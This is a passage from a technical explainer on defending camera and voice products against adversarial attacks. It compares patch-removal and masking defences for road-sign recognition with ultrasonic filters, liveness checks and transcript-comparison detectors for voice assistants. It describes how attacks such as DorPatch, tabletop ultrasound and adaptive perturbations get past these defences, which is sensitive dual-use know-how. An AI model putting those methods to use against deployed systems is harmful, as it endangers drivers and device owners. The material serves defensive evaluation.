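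Accuracy is another obstacle for small models, because the network has to recognise very noisy inputs. With noise of σ = 0.25, the large network that Cohen and colleagues used classified 67% of photographs correctly, and 49% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. To certify a radius of 3, they had to use σ = 1. The network then classified 44% correctly, and 12% correctly with a certified radius of at least 3.

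### Why the guarantee doesn't cover a patch or an injected signal

A length of 1 is enough to change one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels each. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels that changes each by half the brightness range has a length of √2,500 × 0.5 = 25, counting one value per pixel. This is 43 times the radius in the example. Raising the radius to 25 with the same pA would take noise with a standard deviation about 11 times the range from black to white, which would hide any sign. Cohen and colleagues also proved that their guarantee can't extend past R in any direction without further knowledge of the model. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions that cover regions of other shapes, but a certificate for small changes spread over the image still can't cover a large change in one corner.

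An injected signal is also usually far too large a change for smoothing to defend against. An ultrasonic command replaces silence with a clear sentence. The recogniser transcribes that sentence correctly, and smoothing would only make the transcript more stable.

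## Finding and removing adversarial patches while driving

Training on attacked examples only partly protects a model from patches, and the smoothing guarantee doesn't cover them. Before acting on each image, a product can instead try to remove any patch from it. It can search the image for a region with unusual statistics and suppress it, which needs few extra forward passes but gives no guarantee. It can also cover different parts of the image in turn and check whether the model's answer changes. This can give a guarantee but needs many passes.

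### How PatchBlock searches an image

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) proposes a search-based defence for the small computers used in robots and cars. It runs on the main processor while the graphics processor runs the vision model, and the model needs no retraining.

PatchBlock first slides a square window across the image and cuts out a piece at each position. Windows 50 pixels wide worked best. If the window moves 25 pixels at a time, a 224 × 224 image gives about 50 pieces.

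The next step measures how much each window P has in common with its neighbours N, using their mutual information:

I(P; N) = Σ p(a, b) · log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ].

Here a and b are pixel values in the window and in its neighbours, and p is how often a value or a pair of values occurs. Suppose half the pixels are dark and half are bright. The mutual information is 1 bit if paired pixels always match, 0.53 bits if they match 90% of the time, and 0 if they are unrelated. Comparing each window with its neighbours instead of with the whole image cut this step from about 250 ms to 60 ms on a laptop.

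In the team's measurements, windows that overlapped a patch had abnormally high mutual information. *PAD* (2024), another patch-removal method, assumes instead that a patch and its surroundings provide no information about each other. PatchBlock can handle either pattern because its next step looks for windows that differ from the rest in any direction.

That step uses an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that repeatedly cut the data in two until each item stands alone. An unusual item needs fewer cuts. The standard score for an item is

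score = 2^(−h/c),

where h is the average number of cuts it took and c is the number expected for a typical item, about 7 for 50 windows. A window that takes seven cuts scores 0.5, and one that takes only two scores 0.82.

An ordinary isolation forest cuts at random. If five windows have the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 on some measure, a random cut between 1 and 6 separates the 6 from the others 40% of the time. PatchBlock instead chooses the cut that leaves two groups with distant averages and little spread within each, which in this example is the cut between 4 and 6. Its trees therefore need fewer levels, which saves time.

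Finally, PatchBlock rebuilds the suspicious windows with less detail. It uses singular value decomposition, which expresses a window's pixels as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength. PatchBlock keeps enough of the strongest patterns to make up 85% to 90% of the total strength and drops the rest. With strengths of 60, 25, 10 and 5, keeping 85% means keeping the first two patterns. The fine structure that an adversarial patch relies on tends to be in the weaker patterns. If PatchBlock flags part of a real sign by mistake, the sign loses some detail but doesn't disappear.

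### What PatchBlock recovers, and how fast

The table shows PatchBlock's processing time and ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet photographs under the Google Adversarial Patch, a standard attack. The detection images are 416 pixels wide.

| Computer | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, with PatchBlock | Time per small image | Time per detection image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 79.5% | 3.0% | 68.7% | 0.07 s | 0.33 s |
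| Jetson Orin | 79.6% | 3.0% | 68.0% | 0.20 s | 0.78 s |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 78.6% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 0.32 s | 1.38 s |

PatchBlock recovers most of the accuracy lost to adversarial patches. For person detection, it raised the score from 14.28% to 92.86% on one dataset and from 17.07% to 100% on another. These tests may have used very few images, since 14.28% and 92.86% match 2 and 13 out of 14, and 17.07% matches 7 out of 41.

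The paper gives one clean accuracy for each model rather than separate figures with and without PatchBlock. It describes the loss on clean images as minimal, but a carmaker would need to measure it because nearly every frame a car's camera records is clean.

Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues say that PatchBlock can run in real time, but their timings don't support this for a car. A camera delivers a frame every 33 ms. The Orin Nano takes 1.38 seconds to clean one detection image. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels 19 metres and the camera delivers 41 more frames. The larger Jetson takes 0.78 seconds, in which the car travels 11 metres.

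The team suggests cleaning two to four images at once so that the graphics processor is never idle. This can raise throughput but doesn't reduce latency. Even if the Orin Nano could clean four detection images as quickly as one, it would finish fewer than three images per second.

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers the last 50 metres to a sign in 3.6 seconds, enough time for the Orin Nano to clean two frames. That is far too slow for emergency braking, but it may be useful for signs if the car remembers them, since it then needs to detect a hidden sign correctly only once. The defence would have to run alongside the normal detector without delaying it.

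These tests used only standard patches: the Google patch, a similar one called LAVAN, and AdvYOLO for person detection. The paper assumes an attacker who knows the defence, but the team didn't optimise any patch against PatchBlock. The results therefore apply to an attacker who copies an existing patch, not to an adaptive attacker.

### Jedi, ODDR and feature-norm clipping

Jedi searches for regions with high entropy, where pixel values are varied and hard to predict. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), it slides a window over the image to make an entropy map, then uses an autoencoder, a small neural network, to fill in the likely outline of the patch. Jedi paints over that area using its surroundings. The survey reports that it detected 90% of patches on average and reversed up to 94% of successful attacks. *SpaNN* (2025) adapts Jedi to raise an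 alarm when the model's output changes after the repair, which requires running the model a second time.

*ODDR* (Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues, 2023) is PatchBlock's predecessor, from the same laboratory. It uses an ordinary isolation forest to find clusters of unusual windows and then applies singular value decomposition. In the paper's tests, this worked up to 15% better than replacing the suspicious pixels with a single value, such as their average.

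Feature-norm clipping limits the size of feature values inside the model. *PatchGuard* (2020) explains that if each feature depends on only a small part of the image, a patch has to create abnormally large feature values to change the answer. Suppose eight regions each contribute 1 point of evidence for "stop sign" and a ninth, covered by a patch, contributes 20 points for "speed limit". With a limit of 3 points per region, "stop sign" wins by 8 to 3. Clipping happens during the normal forward pass, so it should add little time.

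The next table combines results from the PatchBlock and ODDR papers. The accuracy figures come from different tests, so accuracy without a defence matters as much as accuracy with one.

| Defence | Accuracy under the Google patch, without and with the defence | Time per image | Energy per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchBlock | 3% → 69% | 0.32 s | 15.8 J |
| ODDR | 39% → 79% | 0.43 s | 20.6 J |
| Jedi | 39% → 64% | 1.13 s | 48.9 J |
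| Feature-norm clipping | unclear → 60% | not reported | not reported |

ODDR's higher accuracy doesn't show that it is better than PatchBlock, because ODDR was tested against a weaker attack and on a larger model. The PatchBlock paper's own comparison has the same problem. It labels all its accuracy figures as ResNet-50 results, but five of those for rival defences are identical to figures in the ODDR paper, which used ResNet-152. The figure for feature-norm clipping may not be comparable either.

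The times and energy figures are more useful for ranking the defences, though they come from the developers of PatchBlock and ODDR. The times appear to be for the Orin Nano, while the energy estimates come from power sensors on the laptop. If a batch contained four images, PatchBlock used about 4 joules per image, more than ten times what a larger Jetson uses to run the RetinaNet detector. ODDR took only 34 ms per image on a desktop processor, but that is still longer than one frame lasts.

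### Patches that look ordinary

Search-based defences depend on a patch looking statistically unusual, so an attacker can try to make one that doesn't. *PAD* reports that methods that smooth noisy regions fail against natural-looking patches. It also notes that entropy methods need a threshold based on known clean images and patches, so a threshold set on motorway scenes may be wrong for a street full of posters.

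The ODDR team tested patches designed to resemble real objects. On one person-detection dataset, ODDR's average precision was 65% against these patches and 82% against AdvYOLO. ODDR reversed 47% of successful attacks, while Jedi reversed 51%. On the other dataset, ODDR reversed 90% and Jedi 76%. The results vary too much between datasets to show how either defence would perform on a road.

Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that kept the patch's average pixel value and spread close to those of ordinary pieces of the image. This patch lowered ResNet-50's accuracy only from 78% to 73%, and ODDR raised it back to 76%. The test shows that hiding from the isolation forest can make a patch less effective. But matching two simple statistics is a crude way to hide, and a determined attacker would try other ways.

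Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, found that simple white-box attacks easily broke most earlier defences that clean the image first. One of these defences smooths sharp changes in brightness, and an attacker can beat it by including the same smoothing while optimising the patch. Where a cleaning step has no usable gradient, the attacker can substitute a similar step that has one. This substitution might also work against PatchBlock's decision trees, so a manufacturer should try it before relying on them.

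### Masking twice

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) covers one square area of the image at a time and classifies each masked copy. The masks overlap enough that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is, so the method does not have to recognise the patch.

For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k masks along each side, the masks are s pixels apart and m pixels wide:

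s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and m = p + s − 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the spacing is 33 pixels and each mask is 64 pixels wide. The 36 masks can handle a patch covering about 2% of the image, but each mask hides 8% of it.

If all 36 answers agree, PatchCleanser returns that answer. If they don't, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If all the two-mask answers for one of these minority masks match its original answer, PatchCleanser returns that answer. Otherwise, it returns the majority answer from the first round.

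The result is certain to be correct if the model would classify the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. At least one first-round mask hides the patch and gives the right answer, so the 36 answers can't all agree on a wrong one. If a wrong answer is in the minority, one of the second masks hides the patch and gives the right answer, so the second-round answers don't all match the wrong one. If the right answer is in the minority, the first-round mask that hides the patch removes its influence, and every second mask gives the right answer.

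PatchCleanser's proof covers any patch content and location, even if the attacker knows the defence. It requires that there is only one patch and that it isn't larger than the defender assumed. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser had a clean accuracy of 83.9%, and the guarantee held for 62.1% of test images when the patch covered 2% of the pixels and 46.1% when it covered 8%. A sticker on a traffic sign can easily cover 8% of an image cropped to the sign.

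### Counting the passes

On most clean images, PatchCleanser needs 36 passes with its default masks, which take 432 ms with the 12 ms detector from the earlier examples. If the first-round answers all differ, it needs 36 + 35 × 36 = 1,296 passes, which take 15.6 seconds. Storing results would reduce this to 666 passes, because the order of the two masks doesn't matter. In the researchers' tests, the default setting took 672 ms per image. The fastest setting took 79 ms, but its guarantee held for only 44.3% of images.

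This defence is better suited to a small classifier that reads signs the detector has already found, because the larger Jetson can run the 36 first-round passes within the frame, in about 11 ms. If one mask gives a different answer, the second round takes another 11 ms and the result arrives a frame late. The worst case, 36 rounds of 36 passes, takes about 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 5.5 metres. That delay is acceptable for reading a speed limit.

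*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduces the computation by masking features instead of pixels. The first part of the model runs once, and only the last part runs again for each mask. For this to work, each feature from the first part must depend on only a small area of the image, called its receptive field. If the receptive field is r pixels wide and neighbouring features are s pixels apart, a patch p pixels wide can corrupt at most ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉ features along each axis. For p = 32, r = 17 and s = 8, that is 6 features, which a mask can cover. A smaller receptive field also gives each feature less information, so accuracy falls.

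| Defence on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Guaranteed, 2% patch | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust setting | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCleanser, faster setting | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCURE, intermediate setting | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| PatchCURE, fastest setting | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |

At its fastest setting, PatchCURE adds almost no computation but lowers clean accuracy by about five points. The team measured these speeds on a workstation graphics card and left embedded devices to future work. A carmaker would also have to retrain the model, which PatchCleanser doesn't require.

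In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) say one round of masking is enough, and report a guarantee for 75.5% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image. But by their formula, that setting uses at least 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, far more than the 36 passes PatchCleanser needs for most clean images.

The guarantee also seems to have a gap. CertMask places its masks so that exactly six fully cover any possible patch. If the model's answers differ across masks, CertMask returns the label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if there isn't one. But if the model also gives the right answer under a seventh mask that covers only part of the patch, the right label appears seven times and CertMask returns the majority label, which is wrong. PatchCleanser's second round exists to prevent this kind of error. A manufacturer shouldn't rely on the 75.5% figure without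 resolving the problem.

### Guarantees on the road

PatchCleanser's percentages are measured on a set of labelled test images, so they don't show whether a car's answer for the current frame is safe. The car could check whether every pair of masks leaves the answer unchanged, but Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that this check fails whenever a patch has changed the model's answer, because the mask that hides the patch changes it back. The check fails even when PatchCleanser has recovered the right label.

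MRCert can certify some of these recovered answers with up to four masks at once. It did so for 35.1% of ImageNet images with a patch 16 pixels wide. With 36 mask positions, there are 58,905 ways to choose four, which makes the method impractical for live video.

Guarantees are even harder to provide for object detectors, because a detector has to find and locate several objects at once. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) addresses part of this problem by extending double masking to classifiers that give an image several labels. Small objects are also difficult, because a 64-pixel mask can completely cover a distant pedestrian and leave the model nothing to recognise. The condition for the guarantee then fails for that pedestrian even without an attack.

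### Several small patches

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal extended PatchCleanser to two patches by covering two areas at a time. On a sample of ImageNet images, the guarantee held for 45.8% of images against two patches that each covered 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% against one patch that covered 2%. The computation grows much faster than the number of patches. *DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) calculates that with 36 mask positions, a single round takes 630 passes through the model for two patches and 7,140 for three. Checking the guarantee takes about 198,000 passes for two patches and 25.5 million for three.

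The DorPatch attack exploits this limit. It spreads many small pieces of the patch over the image and, while optimising them, randomly hides parts of the image so that the remaining pieces still fool the model. The attacker needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the defence.

The next table shows PatchCleanser's accuracy on ImageNet when the attacker may change 3% or 12% of the pixels. The ranges cover three mask sizes.

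| Attack | 3% of pixels | 12% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| LAVAN, one patch | 86–91% | 76–82% |
| RP2, several stickers | 56–63% | 17–22% |
| DorPatch | 10–11% | 1% |

RP2 also uses separate stickers, but it does less damage because a mask that hides some of them often stops the attack. With DorPatch, 38% to 50% of the images attacked at the 3% level produced a wrong answer that passed PatchCleanser's certification check. A car could therefore treat a wrong answer as guaranteed, though this doesn't contradict the proof, which assumes a single patch. Covering two areas at a time raised accuracy at the 3% level only to about 16%.

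He and colleagues also stuck printed pieces onto two printed photographs of street signs and filmed them with a phone from 0.4 and 0.7 metres. PatchCleanser classified at most 2.4% of the frames correctly. The test used no real signs and no car. Distance may weaken the attack considerably, because a piece 2 cm across covers about one pixel when a 75 cm sign appears 40 pixels wide.

The DorPatch team didn't test its attack against PatchBlock or ODDR, but small pieces may be a problem for both. Isolation forests work best when unusual items are rare, and DorPatch spreads its pieces across the image. ODDR also ignores any cluster of fewer than 20 to 30 windows. Its windows are 20 pixels wide and placed every 10 pixels, so a square piece 20 pixels wide touches at most 16 of them.

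Adversarial training helped more against DorPatch when the pieces of its patch covered less of the image. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against PGD kept 57% accuracy when DorPatch changed 3% of the pixels, compared with 0.6% for an ordinary network. When DorPatch changed 12% of the pixels, the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell to 13%.

### False signs

Masking can recover a sign that a sticker has hidden or altered, but it can't identify a false one. Covering either a real stop sign or a poster that the detector has mistaken for one removes the stop sign from the output, so its disappearance doesn't show whether the sign was real.

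Searching for patches is similarly difficult when the whole poster is the adversarial pattern, as with DiffSign. The patch-removal tool that worked best against DiffSign also hid nearly all real signs.

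## Screening sound before a device acts on it

Voice products often have half a second or more to check a sound, whereas a camera defence has to finish within about 33 ms, which rules out most of the methods that work well against patches. The extra time allows a voice product to check the sound as it enters the microphone, the differences between several microphones, the recording, and the recogniser's output.

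A check on the recogniser's transcript or confidence may detect an adversarial perturbation, because the perturbation causes the recogniser to make a mistake. A television advertisement, a cloned voice and an ultrasonic command all reach the recogniser as clear speech, which it transcribes correctly, so only a check on where the sound came from can stop them. These include the easiest attacks on voice assistants.

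### Filters and covers at the microphone

An ultrasonic command turns into speech when the microphone's diaphragm and first amplifier square the signal, so a filter has to act before that point. Ning, Wang and Tang (2025) explain in *METAGUARDIAN* that such filters are hard to add to existing devices because microphone makers build the amplifier into closed chips, and an external filter needs its own acoustic sensor and power supply. Adding a filter is easier in a new product because the manufacturer can ask its supplier to put one ahead of the amplifier, but that filter would not remove any squaring in the diaphragm.

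MetaGuardian is a 3D-printed resin cover that filters the sound while it is still in the air. It consists of acoustic metamaterials, structures whose shape determines which frequencies get through, and it needs no power or software. One part contains small cavities that absorb ultrasound. A cavity of depth h with a neck of radius r absorbs most strongly at the frequency

f = v / (4(h + r)),

where v is the speed of sound, 343 m/s. With h = 2 mm and r = 1.5 mm, f is 24.5 kHz. A single cavity covers a range of only 1 to 2 kHz, so blocking everything from 16 to 40 kHz would take about 13 of them. Ning and colleagues placed the cavities in a row, 0.1 mm apart, so that they influence one another. In simulation, each then covered nearly four times its usual range, and three cavities let through less than 15% of the ultrasound. If that figure refers to sound pressure, squaring reduces the recovered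 command to about 2% of its original strength.

The other part is a coiled channel that amplifies sound between 2 and 4 kHz, by up to 38 times in simulation. According to Ning and colleagues, adversarial perturbations lie mostly in this band, while most of what makes speech intelligible lies below it. The amplification should therefore disrupt the attack but leave the owner's command recognisable. In their test, devices with the cover recognised every command from 20 volunteers.

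They tested the cover on nine phones and smart speakers. It stopped more than 97% of adversarial sounds played from 10 cm away and more than 93% of ultrasonic commands sent from half a metre. The figure for adversarial sounds is less impressive than it looks, because they took the attacks' usual success rates from the original studies. In the 2023 test by Wang, Yan and colleagues, two of the same attacks mostly failed even on assistants with no cover. The evidence for protection against lasers is a light measurement, which showed that a 60 mW laser pointer could not shine through the resin.

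The cover defends more convincingly against ultrasonic commands than against adversarial perturbations. An attacker can't avoid the 16–40 kHz band without making the command audible or finding a transmitter and microphone that work at higher frequencies. But the coiled channel changes sound in a fixed, measurable way, so an attacker can account for that change when optimising a perturbation, or place the perturbation below 2 kHz. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that fixed bands don't stop attackers who adapt. They also list bulk as a drawback. The phone version measures 40 × 25 × 15 mm, and a smart speaker needs a smaller block over every microphone. The cover also interferes with ultrasonic gesture sensing and doesn't protect against electromagnetic signals that reach the circuit directly.

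### Traces that ultrasound leaves in the recording

If ultrasound gets in, software can check for the distortion caused by squaring. Apart from a constant and an overall scale, the recovered signal is m + ½m², where m is the spoken command. If m swings evenly between −0.2 and 0.2, the recovered signal swings between −0.18 and 0.22. LipRead, a detector from 2018, measures this asymmetry along with the signal's power and its similarity to delayed copies of itself. These measurements take little computation and don't require an extra forward pass.

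Differences between microphones make this screening difficult. Ning and colleagues recorded the same ultrasonic command on several phones and found that the three measurements LipRead uses varied between devices by 17%, 22% and 81%. On three of the phones, LipRead accepted the attack as genuine. This test comes from the developers of a competing defence, and a manufacturer can do better by setting the threshold separately for each product, but it can't do much about an attacker who shapes the ultrasound in advance to leave less distortion.

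A detector added to somebody else's assistant may raise the alarm only after the assistant has carried out the command. A manufacturer can avoid this by holding the command until the check has finished.

### Ultrasound through a table, and a defence that plays noise

Sound can also reach a device through furniture. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fixed a small transmitter to the underside of a table and sent ultrasonic commands through the tabletop to a phone lying on it. In a solid plate, these waves travel at a speed roughly proportional to the square root of their frequency. A command of up to 4 kHz on a 21 kHz carrier occupies the range from 17 to 25 kHz. The highest frequency travels 21% faster than the lowest, so parts of the command arrive at different times and the words are distorted. The attack estimates the distance to the phone from the sound of the owner putting it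 down, then reshapes the command to compensate. It also imitates the owner's voice, using about five seconds of recorded speech.

The attack woke the assistants on six phones with a median success rate above 89.8%. Half the commands still worked at a distance of 1.1 to 1.6 metres, depending on the table's material. Objects on the table made little difference. The attacker has to prepare the table beforehand, which is easier in a café or shared office than in a home. Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested only phones, and a smart speaker on rubber feet may pick up less of the vibration.

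Their defence plays a computed noise δ, shifted up to 18 kHz, from the phone's own loudspeaker. On its own, the noise has little effect on the recording because the microphone's filter removes it. When an attack arrives on a carrier of frequency f, the squaring in the microphone multiplies the two signals and produces, among other terms,

(1 + m) · δ · cos(2π(f − 18,000)t).

For an attack at 21 kHz, this disturbance appears at around 3 kHz, in the middle of the speech band, and garbles the command. The defence blocked more than 98% of attempts to wake a phone from 50 cm away, whether the attack was DolphinAttack, SUAD or an older tabletop attack. The owner's spoken commands still worked.

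However, the formula suggests that an attack at 40 kHz would put the disturbance at around 22 kHz, where the microphone's filter removes it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues report success above 98% at every carrier frequency they tried, but a manufacturer should include carriers far above 18 kHz in its tests. The noise also repeats in a loop, so an attacker could record it and optimise a command to work despite it. The tests covered commands that wake an assistant, and an assistant that is already listening may be harder to protect.

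The defence has to play sound all day. Liu, Zhu and colleagues expect it to use little power because the loudspeaker is close to the microphone, but even a small constant drain matters in an earbud. Many children and pets can hear sound at 18 kHz. The defence also conflicts with MetaGuardian, which would block the protective noise along with the attack.

### Telling people from loudspeakers

Liveness detection checks whether speech comes from a person who is present or from a loudspeaker, so it addresses the advertisements and cloned voices that filters let through. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ArrayID, which detects live speech using the ring of microphones that many smart speakers already have. The team first presented the system in 2022.

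A mouth and a loudspeaker radiate sound differently, so the differences between microphones carry information about the source. They also depend on where the source is, which is a nuisance. ArrayID reduces this effect by measuring, at each frequency, how much the loudness varies across all N microphones:

A(f) = std(log y₁(f), …, log y_N(f)),

where y is the strength of that frequency at each microphone and std is the standard deviation.

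This helps because of the geometry of a ring. Suppose six microphones are evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of 5 cm, and the talker is in line with one of them. Relative to the centre of the ring, the microphones' distances from the talker differ by −5, −2.5, −2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 5 cm. If the talker moves round by 30 degrees, the differences become −4.3, −4.3, 0, 0, 4.3 and 4.3 cm. The standard deviation is 3.5 cm in both cases. With only two microphones, it would range from 0 to 5 cm depending on the talker's direction.

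This calculation treats the talker as a single point, so it can't explain why people and loudspeakers produce different values. The evidence for ArrayID comes from measurements. Meng and colleagues recorded 20 people and replayed their commands through 14 devices, making 32,780 recordings in total. A small neural network classified each recording using the array measurement and some features of its spectrum.

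| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People and loudspeakers that also appear in the training data | 99.84% |
| Another team's recordings, some outdoors or in vehicles | 97.78% |
| A different room | 99.30% |
| Talker walking | 98.2% |
| Background noise of 45 dB | 98.8% |
| Background noise of 65 dB | 86.3% |
| People who do not appear in the training data | 92.97% on average, 74.53% for the worst case |
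| Replay corrected for the loudspeaker's frequency response | 92.74–100%, depending on the device |

In the main test, ArrayID accepted 13 of 22,539 replayed commands and rejected 40 of 10,241 genuine ones. At that rate, a household that gives 20 commands a day would have one wrongly rejected about every 13 days. If the 7% error rate for new people applies equally to genuine commands, guests would have more than one in every 20 commands wrongly rejected.

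Enrolment largely solves this for the owner. When each person provided about 51 spoken commands, which take less than three minutes, accuracy was 99.14%. ArrayID still caught 99.68% of attacks when its replayed examples came only from other people's recordings, so the owner doesn't have to provide any. However, Meng and colleagues left out of that test two people whose loudspeakers nobody else had used, so the result doesn't show how well ArrayID works on types of loudspeaker missing from its training data, and new models come out every year. Results varied even among loudspeakers it had been trained on. With little training data, ArrayID accepted 4.14% of replays from one portable speaker and none from several others.

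The check took 0.12 seconds for six microphones and 0.38 seconds for eight on a desktop processor. The network has about 9,000 weights, less than a quarter as many as the MLPerf keyword spotter. Storing the sound takes more memory. Three seconds from six microphones, at 48,000 samples per second and 16 bits per sample, occupy 1.7 MB, which fits in a smart speaker but not in the 256 kB earbud chip from the earlier example.

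None of the attacks in these tests targeted the array measurement itself. The corrected replay, for instance, targeted detectors that use one microphone. Liveness detection also blocks people who speak through a speech-generating device, so the product's owner needs a way to exempt them.

### Separating the driver from everyone else

The seats and loudspeakers in a car are fixed, which makes it easier to work out where a voice comes from. *SIEVE* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that uses this to accept commands only from the driver. The researchers tested it in a Toyota Camry with two microphones 5 cm apart.

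SIEVE first checks whether the sound comes from several loudspeakers, as it would if a song with a hidden command played on the car's stereo. Copies of the sound from different loudspeakers arrive at slightly different times. If one loudspeaker is 1.5 metres farther away than another, its copy arrives 4.3 ms later. SIEVE compares the recording with delayed versions of itself and finds the delays that match best. These delays are mostly close to zero for a single source but scattered for several.

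Next, SIEVE checks whether a single source is a person or a loudspeaker. Small loudspeakers reproduce low frequencies poorly, so SIEVE calculates how much of the sound's power lies below 2 kHz. An attacker can boost the low frequencies to compensate, but this leaves tiny ripples in the waveform. SIEVE detects them by counting the samples that are higher or lower than both their neighbours. In human speech, such samples typically make up less than 35% of the total.

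| Check | Engine idling | Local streets, about 20 mph | Highway, about 50 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source or several, all recordings | 83.3% | 73.8% | 71.4% |
| One source or several, single-source recordings only | 100% | 83.3% | 58.3% |
| Person or loudspeaker | 97.46% | 96.75% | 94.20% |

SIEVE's weak result was on the highway, where it mistook more than 40% of single-source recordings for sound from several loudspeakers. The percentages imply that only 12 such recordings were tested, and these were played through a loudspeaker. But if SIEVE misjudged drivers' voices as often, the car would reject about four in ten legitimate commands before running the other checks. A simpler option for this step is to compare the microphone signal with whatever the car's audio system is playing, including the other side of a phone call, since the system has an exact copy of it.

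The last check uses direction. Sound from an angle α to the line between the microphones reaches one of them earlier than the other by

ΔN = D · fs · cos α / v samples,

where D is the distance between the microphones, fs is the sampling rate and v is the speed of sound. With D = 0.05 m and 96,000 samples per second, the largest possible difference is 14 samples. Wang, Cao and colleagues turned the pair so that the driver's voice reaches both microphones at the same moment. SIEVE accepts differences of up to 2 samples, which corresponds to about 8 degrees on either side. The passenger behind the driver, who is the hardest to tell apart, produced a difference of 6 samples.

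This check was 96.76% accurate on 2,437 short segments of sound. For the driving tests, Wang, Cao and colleagues report the measured differences instead of an accuracy. On the highway, the driver's average shifted to 1.1 samples (standard deviation 2.1), and the average for the passenger behind was −4.6 (standard deviation 3.8). Individual measurements for the driver and passenger therefore overlap, so a carmaker should base the decision on a whole command. If the driver leans towards the armrest, SIEVE can also accept a wider range of directions, provided the wake word sounds like the driver's earlier ones.

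Together, the three checks took 214 ms and used 144 MB of memory on a laptop in unoptimised code, which is fast enough for a voice command. The study dates from 2020 and used one car, so its percentages are a starting point for a carmaker's own tests. But checking the direction of a voice is useful almost regardless of those percentages, because a passenger who imitates the driver's voice is still speaking from a different seat.

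### Comparing two transcripts

A device can check a recording for signs that the recogniser is transcribing it wrongly. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) transcribes each recording twice, once unchanged and once after a transformation such as removing detail. Adversarial perturbations are fragile, so the transformation often changes the transcript of an adversarial recording, while ordinary speech gives nearly the same transcript both times.

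WaveGuard measures the difference between two transcripts by their character error rate (CER), which is the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer transcript. WaveGuard flags the recording if the CER exceeds a threshold. The next table uses a threshold of 0.3 for illustration. The first three rows are transcripts from the paper and the last is invented.

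| First transcript | After the transformation | Edits / length | CER | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hey google (adversarial) | this is no place for you | 19 / 24 | 0.79 | Yes |
| hey google cancel my medical appointment (adversarial) | hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment | 6 / 43 | 0.14 | No |
| i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about (genuine) | unchanged | 0 / 47 | 0 | No |
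| off (genuine) | of | 1 / 3 | 0.33 | Yes |

In the first row, the transformation removed the perturbation and restored the original sentence. The attack in the second row, built to survive room echoes, also survived this transformation, which rounded each sample to 6 bits. A more disruptive transformation broke the attack. The last row shows a problem with short commands, where one wrong letter is enough to cross the threshold. A product with a fixed list of commands can avoid this by checking whether both transcripts lead to the same action.

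Hussain and colleagues tested five transformations on 100 recordings and their adversarial versions. They then designed an adaptive attack that alters a recording until its transcripts before and after transformation both contain the attacker's command. The table gives WaveGuard's detection accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. It also gives the size of the attack's alterations, measured as the largest change to any sample in a recording, on a scale up to 32,768, and averaged over the recordings.

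| Transformation | Standard attack | Adaptive attack, changes up to 500 | Change that defeats the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 6 bits | 98.5% | 50% | 215 |
| Reducing the sampling rate and restoring it | 100% | 50% | 342 |
| Weakening very low and very high frequencies | 99.5% | 50% | 92 |
| Rebuilding from a Mel spectrogram | 100% | 95.5% | 2,461 |
| Rebuilding by linear predictive coding | 100% | 86.0% | 2,167 |

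Simple compression preserves most of the original waveform, so an attacker can defeat it with a slightly stronger perturbation. The last two transformations discard the waveform and rebuild the speech from a description of how it sounds. A Mel spectrogram records how the energy in each of 80 frequency bands changes over time, with the bands spaced roughly as human hearing separates them. It omits phase, the exact timing of the waves, so the software has to estimate it. Linear predictive coding describes the shape of the speaker's vocal tract in each 25 ms window and recreates the sound by passing random noise through a filter that models that shape.

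Both transformations remove perturbations confined to the fine detail of the waveform. To survive, a perturbation has to change the energy in the frequency bands or the apparent shape of the vocal tract, which are what people hear. The perturbations that defeated these transformations were more than 25 times as large as those that fool an undefended recogniser. As with quantised models, part of this advantage may come from making the search for a perturbation harder, because the attack has to compute gradients through the rebuilding process. A better search might succeed with smaller changes.

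An audible perturbation can also be useful to an attacker, because even a loud one may go unnoticed when the command is hidden in music. Hussain and colleagues supplied all recordings as files to two now-old recognisers, DeepSpeech and Google's Lingvo, and tried the adaptive attack only on DeepSpeech. A version of WaveGuard adapted to audio language models did little better than guessing against AudioHijack.

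WaveGuard needs no retraining and no access to the recogniser beyond its text output, so it works with a recogniser from another company. However, it has to run the recogniser twice. On a server processor, Hussain and colleagues measured an average of 2.5 seconds for DeepSpeech and 0.6 seconds for the Mel transformation. If both recognitions run at the same time, the delay grows by about a fifth, but the computation still more than doubles.

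### Reading the recogniser's own uncertainty

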